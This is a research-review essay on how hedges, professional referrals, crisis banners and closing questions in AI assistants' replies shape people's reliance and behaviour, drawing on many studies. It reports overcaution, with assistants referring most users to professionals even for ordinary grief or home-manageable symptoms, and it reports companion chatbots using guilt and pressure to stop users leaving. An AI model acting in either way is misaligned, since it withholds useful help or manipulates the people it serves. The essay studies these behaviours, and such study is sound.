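The hedges also seem to have made people warier of the whole system. Within the first-person group, people were about as accurate after unhedged replies (73.6%) as after hedged ones (75.7%), so most of the improvement can't have come from the hedged replies themselves. This group was also less willing to use the system again. General wariness is sensible when a system is wrong half the time, but it would be much less useful with a more accurate one.

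Most people in the hedged groups thought the system hedged because it had trouble with the question. A few suspected it was avoiding liability or following a rule about medical advice. Someone who holds this second view has no particular reason to check the answer.

### What readers make of a model's confidence

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability. The probability of the option it chooses is a measure of its internal confidence and gives some indication of which answers are wrong, but users don't normally see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with the judgements of 301 people in the US, who read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

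They measured calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (*n* ÷ *N*) × |average confidence − share right|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. If readers are 90% confident in a group of answers and only 60% of those answers are right, that group has a gap of 30 percentage points.

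The other measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The internal confidence of the three models, all now old, scored between 75% and 78%. Readers scored 59% or 60% and were also worse calibrated, so the explanations had left out most of the information in the models' own probabilities.

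Steyvers and colleagues then varied how certain the explanations sounded and how long they were. Readers were more confident when the wording sounded more certain, but also when the explanation was longer. Long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, produced more confidence than short ones, and short ones produced more than a bare nine-word statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words did not help readers pick out wrong answers. A developer that makes replies longer by default may therefore increase reliance without changing any hedges.

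When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination improved, but their own answers to the questions did not. Readers had gone along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help a reader much without a better one. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, which may be why hedges helped them.

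The choice of phrase can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% on "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little. But the overall range is far wider than the 6-point drop that Kim and colleagues found. The replies in Kim and colleagues' study also contained an explanation and links, whereas a bare answer gives people little besides the phrase to go on. Real assistants' replies are usually more like those with an explanation and links.

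### More detail about uncertainty

If one hedge for a whole answer is too crude, an assistant could show which parts are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people and a design much like Kim and colleagues', again with eight medical questions, four of them answered wrongly. It used visual displays instead of worded hedges. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. A third saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain. The fourth saw no display of uncertainty.

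Shading some of the AI's words raised agreement with it from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong, so people accepted more answers but got no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. They may have assumed that the unshaded words were safe to trust.

The diagram left agreement unchanged, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and made fewer web searches. The diagram and the bar both lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 on a five-point scale to 3.96 and 4.09 respectively. None of the displays detectably changed how many questions people got right.

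The result for shading is barely statistically significant, and Villavicencio and colleagues tested many outcomes, so it may be due to chance. The fall in link clicks is larger, but the diagram gave people extra arguments as well as percentages. Those arguments may have taken the place of the links, which a worded hedge wouldn't do.

Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers have studied underreliance less, although it can do as much harm. An intervention can easily reduce one while increasing the other. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 400-person experiment with logic puzzles and estimation tasks that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each intervention reduced overreliance in at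 least some versions, but they generally did not help people judge better when to rely on the AI. Some participants became more confident after misjudging when to rely on it.

Telling users what to check may help more. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that links each doubtful passage to a reason for the doubt and a possible next step. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient than confidence cues alone did. The study was very small, but the idea is easy to apply to ordinary replies. An assistant that says "I'm not sure the museum opens on Mondays, so check its website" gives the user something to do, unlike one that only says "I may be wrong."

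### Can a model hedge in the right places?

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much the effect of hedging depends on which answers are hedged. In one version of its experiment, the researchers placed hedges ideally, on only the 36 turns in which the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns fell from 79% to 74%, which was not a statistically significant change.

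In the other version, the model's own uncertainty determined which turns were hedged. Of these, 29 were wrong and 13 were right. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance, and acceptance of the right ones fell from 87% to 49%. These drops amount to about five fewer accepted turns of each kind. So although about 70% of the hedges were on wrong turns, they did roughly as much harm as good, if rejecting a right turn is as bad as accepting a wrong one. The numbers are small, and the balance could easily differ in another task.

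*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models use hedges consistently. If a model always used "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, users could learn to allow for that. Liu and Cohan estimated confidence by asking 13 models the same questions repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the original. They then calculated the average confidence for each hedge.

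These averages held up fairly well on new questions of the same kind but less well on different tasks. The typical error grew from 11 percentage points to 26 for GPT-5 and from 8 to 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user who has learned what "probably" means when GPT-5 answers one kind of question can't safely assume it means the same for another.

The average confidence behind different hedges was also quite similar. For most models, the order of hedges by average confidence was much the same from task to task, but largely because unhedged sentences were consistently at the top. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users of models like these can learn more from whether a sentence is hedged than from whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly". Liu and Cohan had instructed the models to hedge when uncertain, so the results may not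 describe how the models hedge by default.

Part of the problem is turning a probability into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as floods and asked them to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again, but they did not reliably choose phrases expressing greater likelihood for higher probabilities. Giving them the most likely value directly did not fix this. Six of the nine were small open models, and the scoring penalised models for leaving phrases unused, so the overall result is weak evidence about the best assistants.

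Training can make a model's hedges match its internal confidence more closely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first rewarded models for giving each sentence a number that matched their internal confidence, then used a second model to turn the numbers into natural hedges. The improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data, and the models' answers stayed as accurate as before. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has high internal confidence in it, and a perfectly faithful hedge would convey that confidence to the user.

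Users may not put much pressure on developers to fix overconfidence. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people's trust in a chatbot fell by 1.42 points when they learned that an answer was wrong and rose by only 0.45 when they learned that it was right. The confidence the chatbot had expressed made much less difference (d = 0.11, with slightly larger falls after high confidence). People reacted mostly to the mistake rather than the overconfidence, and outside an experiment they often never discover the mistake.

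### The same certainty in seven languages

A company's specification usually applies in every language its assistant uses. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of certainty in seven languages. Native speakers then gave a lower and an upper limit for the probability the AI seemed to assign to each answer.

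On average, English speakers put the answers between 39% and 61%, Italian speakers between 47% and 69%, and Japanese speakers between 34% and 60%. Compared with most others, Italian and Hindi speakers read the least certain answers as more confident, and Japanese speakers read the most certain answers as less confident. An instruction to "express moderate doubt" could therefore lead Italian speakers to rely on answers more than Japanese speakers do.

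However, only seven to ten people rated each language, and the model wrote the hedges separately in each one. The difference may therefore come from the model writing stronger phrases in Italian rather than from readers interpreting hedges differently. Either way, a developer can't assume that a hedging default tested in English will have the same effect in other languages. Even within a language, the typical rater gave a range more than 20 points wide, so no choice of words will convey a precise probability.

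### What changes when the default changes

Suppose a developer tells its model to hedge more but doesn't improve its choice of which answers to hedge. For illustration, assume that among the 1,000 answers in the first table, people rely on 80% of the unhedged ones and 70% of the hedged ones, whether or not the answers are right.

| Which answers get a hedge | Right answers people rely on | Wrong answers people rely on |
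|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 80 |
| All | 630 | 70 |
| Mostly the doubtful ones | 711 | 72 |

Hedging every answer stops people from relying on 10 wrong answers, but also on 90 right ones. Hedging mostly the doubtful answers stops them from relying on 8 of the wrong answers and only 9 of the right ones.

Whether the extra hedges are worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. They do more good than harm when

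(1 − *a*) × *w* × *C*<sub>wrong</sub> > *a* × *r* × *C*<sub>right</sub>

where *a* is the share of answers that are right, and *w* and *r* are the falls in reliance on wrong and right answers. *C*<sub>wrong</sub> is the cost of relying on a wrong answer, and *C*<sub>right</sub> is the cost of not relying on a right one. If reliance falls equally on both, an assistant that is right 90% of the time should hedge everything only if relying on a wrong answer costs more than nine times as much as passing over a right one. That may well be true of a tax return, where passing over a right answer might just mean spending ten minutes checking it. It is rarely true of a film recommendation.

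A hedge can reduce reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones, because people who check can sometimes tell them apart. In the first-person group of Kim and colleagues' experiment, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If the AI gave 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, users would make 15 more mistakes on the right answers and 42 fewer on the wrong ones, or 27 fewer overall. If it gave 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, they would make 27 more mistakes on the right answers and about 8 fewer on the wrong ones, or about 19 more overall.

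This calculation assumes people would react to hedges the same way if the AI were more accurate. It may also exaggerate the harm, because on questions the AI got right, people in the hedged groups did no worse overall than people who saw no hedges. But it shows why a hedge that helps users of a poor model can hurt users of a good one. At 99% accuracy, if reliance falls equally, the nine-fold threshold becomes 99-fold. So a developer that keeps the same hedging rate as its model improves makes the default worse for many everyday questions.

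Conversation logs don't easily show whether hedging changes how far people rely on an answer. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, they record what users say next but mostly not what they believe or decide. A drop in follow-up questions after a hedge could mean that users went to check the answer or that they ignored the hedge. To find out, a developer would have to use questions with known answers and measure reliance on the assistant's right and wrong answers separately.

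## Do referrals to professionals change what people do?

A hedge usually leaves users to decide what to do about the doubt, but a referral tells them.

If someone tells an assistant that they have had chest pain since this morning, the reply "I'm an AI, not a doctor" is a general disclaimer, because it describes the assistant and would fit any medical question. "Call an ambulance now" is a specific referral, because it depends on the symptoms. A crisis referral directs someone who may be suicidal to a helpline, and some products show it in a banner separate from the model's reply. Disclaimers have become rare in most models, but referrals are still very common.

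### How often assistants give them

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions. It counted a disclaimer only if the output explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The average disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models.

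The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the later averages mix several companies' models, so the exact rate of decline means little. But disclaimers also declined within OpenAI's models, to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Sharma and colleagues chose not to count phrases such as "consult your physician" as disclaimers, so their result doesn't show whether referrals declined too.

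Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, counted disclaimers and referrals separately. They asked 41 models for advice about 19 invented mental health cases, each written as if by the person, by a relative and by a clinician. When the person or a relative was asking, about 95% of replies advised consulting a professional, but only 14% included a disclaimer. Disclaimer rates varied widely between models, with 21 models including one in fewer than 2% of replies and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 91%.

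The 95% is probably a little high, because an AI model counted the referrals. In a sample that people also checked, the model found referrals in 85% of replies and the people found them in 74%. The people agreed with each other on only 77% of replies, so it is fairly unclear what counts as a referral.

Models also referred people who probably didn't need professional help. One case described ordinary grief three weeks after a spouse's death, and 79% of replies advised consulting a professional. At these rates, a referral is a very weak sign of how serious a user's problem is.

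Users who get a referral may also get less information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked simply what the models would recommend, 92% of replies to clinicians suggested this drug, compared with 18% of replies to patients. Patients who aren't told about it might still hear about it if they go to a doctor.

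Referrals are sometimes missing where people need them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rated 128 of 400 real health conversations from four countries as high-risk. In 56 of those, ChatGPT either went beyond what it could safely answer and didn't refer the user to a professional, or played down the urgency.

Crisis banners seem less dependable than referrals in the text of a reply. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health tool OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, and a banner linking to the US crisis line appeared for only four. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 replies when the description covered only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. The replies without a banner still recommended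 seeing a doctor within two days, so these users would have received a referral of some kind.

A reply can include a helpline number and still be unsafe. In an example from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Grok 4.3 gave a simulated teenager two crisis lines while validating her suicidal thoughts. A developer that counted only referrals would score this reply as a success.

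### Whether people follow the advice

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would randomly include or omit a referral in an assistant's replies and then check who saw a doctor. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of advice, from experiments with imagined symptoms and from telephone services.

General disclaimers probably do little. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people who read advice with disclaimers attached still found it credible and rated the disclaimers' influence as moderate. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference. This is weak evidence, because people aren't very good at judging what has influenced them. But a general disclaimer also gives readers nothing to act on, which is another reason to expect little effect.

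*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

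In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions. Many people may therefore say yes out of politeness, or because the suggestions were easy to follow. Luettgau and colleagues could not check what people actually did. Still, more than 60% reported following advice even when it was hard to reverse or had serious consequences, so people don't seem to follow only trivial suggestions.

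Following the advice didn't leave people measurably better off. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the groups no longer differed.

Luettgau and colleagues did not report separately on advice to see a professional. I expect the share of people who follow it to be lower than 75.6%. Booking an appointment takes more effort than most of what a chatbot recommends, and in the Swiss ordering experiment a five-minute form stopped many firms from getting free items they had said they wanted. People in the trial were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, although this is only a correlation. A referral that appears in nearly every reply is unlikely to be surprising.

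### Choosing where to seek care

Many people consult a chatbot when a referral could affect what they do. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41%, or about 13% of all US adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people make better decisions about what care to seek. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a patient and asked them to choose among five options, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and the others used their usual methods, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

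When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full descriptions, the models chose the right option 56.3% of the time. People using the same models were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the people without a chatbot. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

One problem was that people left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the user's first message was incomplete. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

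The models in this experiment are now old, and choosing for an imagined patient is different from choosing while in pain. But the result is a reason not to assume that the referrals a model gives in tests match what users will do. Some users never get the right referral because they describe their symptoms badly, and others get it but choose something else.

Tests of newer models mostly measure only the replies. Ramaswamy and colleagues' best-known result is that ChatGPT Health failed to send 52% of emergencies to an emergency department. That percentage comes from 64 replies to four descriptions of two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. In the 33 wrong replies, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It made no such mistakes in 128 replies about textbook emergencies such as strokes.

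The 52% also depends on how the researchers asked the questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four cases to six other models. The error rate was 17% when the models had to pick one of four letters, as in the original test, and 50% when they answered reworded versions in their own words. All the wrong free-text answers recommended care the same day, so the disagreement was about whether that was soon enough.

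In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three consumer chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems in July 2026, 50 of which described emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough for 8% of the emergencies, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 16% and Grok 4.1 for 22%.

Assistants also send people to doctors unnecessarily. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of its replies about problems that people could safely watch at home, though it never sent them to an emergency department. When it was given only symptoms, which is all most people have at home, it recommended a doctor in 95% of these replies, compared with 34% when it also had measurements such as temperature or a blood count.

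A single reply can also contain several referrals. Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.5 "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" It advised sitting down and drinking water, then listed more than a dozen signs that would warrant calling an ambulance, and only at the end asked what the dizziness felt like. This reply would be included in a count of referrals, but a dizzy reader could reasonably take it as advice either to rest or to call for help.

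### Telephone triage in England

The closest large-scale precedent is NHS 111, the phone line for people in England who need medical help but may not need an ambulance. Most of the staff who answer have no clinical training. They ask the questions a computer program gives them, so, as with an assistant, the same set of rules determines where every caller is referred.

*Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber to hospital records from 2013 to 2017. The table shows how many callers went to an emergency department within 48 hours.

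| Advice | Share who went |
|---|---|
| Go to an emergency department | 68.6% |
| See a GP, pharmacist or similar service | 8.5% |
| Look after yourself at home | 18.2% |

The last group includes people who hung up before getting any advice, which may be why its percentage is higher than the one above it. The 68.6% figure may be slightly low, because the records cover only full emergency departments at 13 hospital trusts, and some callers may have gone elsewhere.

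Most people therefore did what the service advised. But the gap between 68.6% and 18.2% overstates the effect of the advice, because callers with worse symptoms were more likely to be told to go, and many of them would have gone anyway.

Callers also seem to have known things the program missed. Hospitals admitted 37% of those who went after being advised to stay at home or see a GP, but only 16% of those who went because the service sent them. Overall, the advice still directed sicker people to higher levels of care. Counting everyone who received each kind of advice, whether or not they went to hospital, hospitals admitted 11% of the people directed to an emergency department and about 4% of those directed to lower levels of care.

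It is unclear whether NHS 111 has increased or reduced the pressure on hospitals. The service sent an ambulance after 11.5% of the calls, and about 30% of those patients did not end up in an emergency department. Some of these ambulances were presumably unnecessary, but call records can't show how many callers would have called one themselves. To find out, researchers would have to compare areas with and without the service, before and after it began. Lewis and colleagues cite earlier studies, some of which suggest that the service increased the pressure and others that it reduced it. *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First* reports little definitive evidence that phone or online triage manages emergency demand effectively.

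A referral's effect also depends on whether the service has room. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* (Pilbery, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that NHS 111 directs about 48% of callers to primary care, such as a GP, but that researchers have rarely checked whether GPs can see them all. People who can't get an appointment may go to hospital instead. Lewis and colleagues' figures fit this possibility. Of the callers told to contact primary care within an hour, 15.1% went to an emergency department, compared with 3.4% of those told to do so within a day, though the first group was probably also sicker.

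### Do helpline notices lead to calls?

Many people who see a helpline's details don't use them. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. Around 70% of them have high scores, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

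These people had already found the helpline's website, so they may be more open to calling than someone who sees a banner in the middle of a conversation about something else. But some of them may have chosen an anonymous test because they didn't want to talk to anyone.

More people follow a referral after speaking to a person. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes a study of 376 callers to the US crisis line. Of the suicidal or distressed callers whom the line referred to mental health care, 44% used it. The others most often gave their attitudes to treatment, the cost or practical obstacles as reasons for not doing so.

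Neither figure shows how many people call because of a notice, since some would have called without one. A crisis banner can still be worthwhile when few people respond, because it takes a second to read and even a few extra calls could be worth a great deal. But a developer can't assume that a user who has seen the number has got help.

### Where to set the threshold

An assistant that refers more people will catch more emergencies and also send more people for care they don't need. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users ask a million questions about symptoms and 2% of them describe something urgent. A developer then makes the assistant more cautious, and it refers 95% of the urgent cases instead of 90%, and 30% of the rest instead of 20%. The change adds 1,000 referrals for urgent cases and 98,000 for the rest.

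| | Before | After | Extra referrals | Extra visits if half comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases (20,000) | 18,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Other cases (980,000) | 196,000 | 294,000 | 98,000 | 49,000 |

The change halves the share of urgent cases that the assistant misses. It also produces 98 unnecessary referrals for each extra urgent case it catches, because so few of the questions are urgent.

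If half of the users comply, both totals fall by half and the ratio stays the same. Compliance here counts only people who go because of the referral, not those who would have gone anyway. The NHS 111 figures of 68.6% and 18.2% are about 50 percentage points apart, but that gap probably overstates the effect of the advice, so half may be too high an estimate.

People with urgent problems may also be more likely to follow the advice because they feel worse. If 70% of them followed it and only 30% of the others did, the change would lead to 700 urgent visits and 29,400 unnecessary ones, or 42 for each urgent visit.

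Assuming equal compliance, the more cautious default does more good than harm when

*u* × *h* × *B* > (1 − *u*) × *f* × *C*

where *u* is the share of questions that are urgent, *h* is the rise in referrals among urgent cases and *f* is the rise among the others. *B* is the benefit of getting one urgent case to care, and *C* is the cost of one unnecessary visit. With the numbers above, *B* has to be more than 98 times *C*.

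Whether these referrals are worthwhile depends largely on where the assistant sends people. Calling a pharmacist takes little effort, so 98 calls may be justified if they catch one serious asthma attack. Ninety-eight trips to an emergency department would be much harder to justify, partly because they make other patients wait longer. A specification with only the instruction to "recommend professional help when in doubt" leaves out this distinction.

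Each extra visit may also do more harm as the number of visits rises. NHS 111 receives 20.6 million calls a year, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026). If one in 60 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked about a symptom, ChatGPT would receive about that many symptom questions in a week. The more cautious default would then produce nearly two million extra unnecessary referrals a week, spread across many countries. Clinics with spare appointments could see some of these patients, but full clinics would have to turn other patients away.

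A developer can avoid some of this trade-off by making the assistant better at telling urgent cases from the rest, which often requires asking the user a question first. Hua and colleagues found that when a recommendation required more information, a model asked for it only 33.5% of the time, even when instructed to be brief, safe and focused on what the user should do.

Suppose asking one question let the assistant refer 95% of urgent cases while still referring only 20% of the others. If each of the million users took ten seconds to answer, the total would be about 2,800 hours, or less than two minutes for each unnecessary referral avoided. But some people would leave without answering, just as nearly 18% of NHS 111 callers hang up before they reach an adviser. If about one in 20 users with urgent cases left, the assistant would refer no more urgent cases than it did before the change.

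## Do closing questions and offers keep people talking?

The answer to a clarifying question can change an assistant's advice, as when the assistant asks someone with a headache how suddenly the pain started. A closing question, such as "Would you like some tips for sleeping better?", comes after the assistant has answered the user. The user may want the tips, but an assistant can add a question like this to any reply, even when there is nothing left to do.

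Clarifying questions may save turns later. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. This group accepted 60% of its replies unchanged, compared with 46% for the other group, and wrote fewer requests for changes.

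But two of the three replies each person saw broke one of the stated requirements. People accepted 52% of these faulty replies after answering questions and 39% without. They also spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81. Errors were easier to miss when they concerned something the assistant had asked about. For example, it might ask whether the user wanted to fit the lock themselves, then recommend a do-it-yourself lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one. People accepted 60% of replies with this kind of error and 43% of those with other errors.

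The questions may be only part of the cause. Zheng and colleagues picked the preferences at random for the group without questions, so the replies suited people less well and gave them more reason to ask for changes. The researchers deliberately tested questions and better-fitting replies together, because users encounter them together. Their results therefore don't show whether a question alone would make people less careful.

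### How often assistants ask

Developers don't seem to publish how often their assistants end with a question. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) gives one of the few counts, from university computer science courses. About 11% of conversations included a question at the end of a reply. Students ignored about 70% of these questions in higher-level courses, but answered about 46% in a course called Computer Science for STEM.

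These assistants mostly taught in a Socratic style, so a closing question may have been part of the lesson. The figures are therefore a poor guide to whether closing questions keep people talking to ChatGPT or Claude. Some of the students who answered would also have continued the conversation without a question.

Hua and colleagues found in their health tests that clarifying questions can be rare even where they matter. An assistant can evidently ask too few useful questions and still add unnecessary closing questions.

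In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models for "engagement hooks" and eight other behaviours, such as flattery and claiming to have feelings. They define hooks as tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Across all nine behaviours, failure rates ranged from 13.8% of checks for Grok-4.7 to 67.3% for Grok-3, which was released 19 months earlier. Hooks were not among the three most common failures. But Huang and colleagues chose messages likely to trigger these behaviours, so the rates don't show how often hooks appear in ordinary use.

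### What developers have changed

OpenAI has been cutting back on closing questions and offers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026 reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". OpenAI also describes a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as asking "fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". The notes don't give the rates of teaser-style phrasing before and after the March update.

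The habit may persist. In *Serious Report*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a teacher who pays for ChatGPT complains about forced follow-up suggestions in GPT-5.6. One complaint can't show how common the suggestions are, but it shows that they can annoy heavy users.

Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps. The July 2026 prompt in *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) limits Claude to one question per reply and instructs it to try answering an ambiguous request before asking for clarification. If a user is ready to leave, the prompt instructs Claude not to ask them to stay or try to get another message.

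An unofficial comparison of two earlier prompts, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, includes a more specific rule that Claude should not end a reply by offering to look up something the user has already asked for, and should save such offers for new work. If someone asks for train times, "Would you like me to look those up?" makes them send another message to get what they requested, while an offer to check hotels too would propose something new.

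Anthropic has also removed some rules of this kind. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to a machine-written summary in the post, the newer prompt no longer has explicit rules against inviting users to continue the conversation or repeating that Claude is willing to talk. Claude may not do these things more often as a result, since Anthropic may have trained the model to avoid them without an instruction.

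Willison also gives an example of an ordinary offer. After drawing a birthday banner for a child, Fable 5.1 offered to add his name or age, or to change the colours to match the party.

### Goodbyes and autoplay

Some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, put much more pressure on users to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) had GPT play a user on six of these apps. After the chatbot's fourth reply, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded its response. They identified six manipulative tactics in 1,200 responses. Some chatbots implied that leaving would hurt them, while others pressed the user with questions or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. In separate experiments, such tactics kept people chatting after they had tried to leave.

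Unlike the companion apps' messages, an offer to draft an email usually comes before the user has said they are leaving, and the user can ignore it without seeming to hurt anyone. It is a little like the apps' pressing questions, because people may feel that any question deserves a reply. But an appeal to guilt probably has a much larger effect, so the companion apps are weak evidence about ordinary offers.

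*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested a feature that involves no emotional appeal: Netflix normally starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. For 10 to 17 days, 38 people turned autoplay off and another 38 left it on. Viewing sessions, which usually lasted about 56 minutes, were 17.6 minutes shorter without autoplay. Both groups watched more than usual during the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, but the daily increase was 21 minutes smaller for people without autoplay.

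Autoplay is a default because another episode starts if the viewer does nothing, whereas an assistant that ends with a question sends nothing more until the user replies. An assistant's offer is therefore more like Netflix's "Next Episode" button, which stays on the screen even with autoplay off. Both groups had this button, so the experiment doesn't measure its effect on viewing.

Several participants thought that having to press the button made them more aware of how much they were watching. An assistant already waits for the user to write something after every reply, so a closing offer probably prolongs a conversation much less than autoplay prolongs a viewing session. Autoplay is a better comparison for an assistant that takes the next step unless the user stops it.

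### A month of daily conversations

Researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran a much longer experiment, in which they asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice) and a type of interaction (text, neutral voice or expressive voice). They did not vary closing questions, so the trial can't show whether such questions keep people talking, but it is useful evidence on what might happen if they led to more personal conversations.

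In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed the results for 981 people. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, a human or both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
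| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Personal conversations seem to have made people more willing to confide in an AI. But Shi and colleagues relied on survey answers and didn't track whom people actually turned to. They also excluded people who missed too many of the daily tasks or surveys. More than 2,500 people had enrolled, and those who kept up the habit for a month may have been unusually open to it.

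Much shorter contact also had an effect. In two other experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger. People who had originally wanted a human also became more likely to choose the AI, although it got better ratings than the strangers mainly from people who had chosen it.

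In the month-long trial, people whose chatbot asked more personal questions were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. This is only a correlation, and people who share their problems give the chatbot more to ask about. A similar measure, how often the chatbot asked about personal information, did not predict people's preferences.

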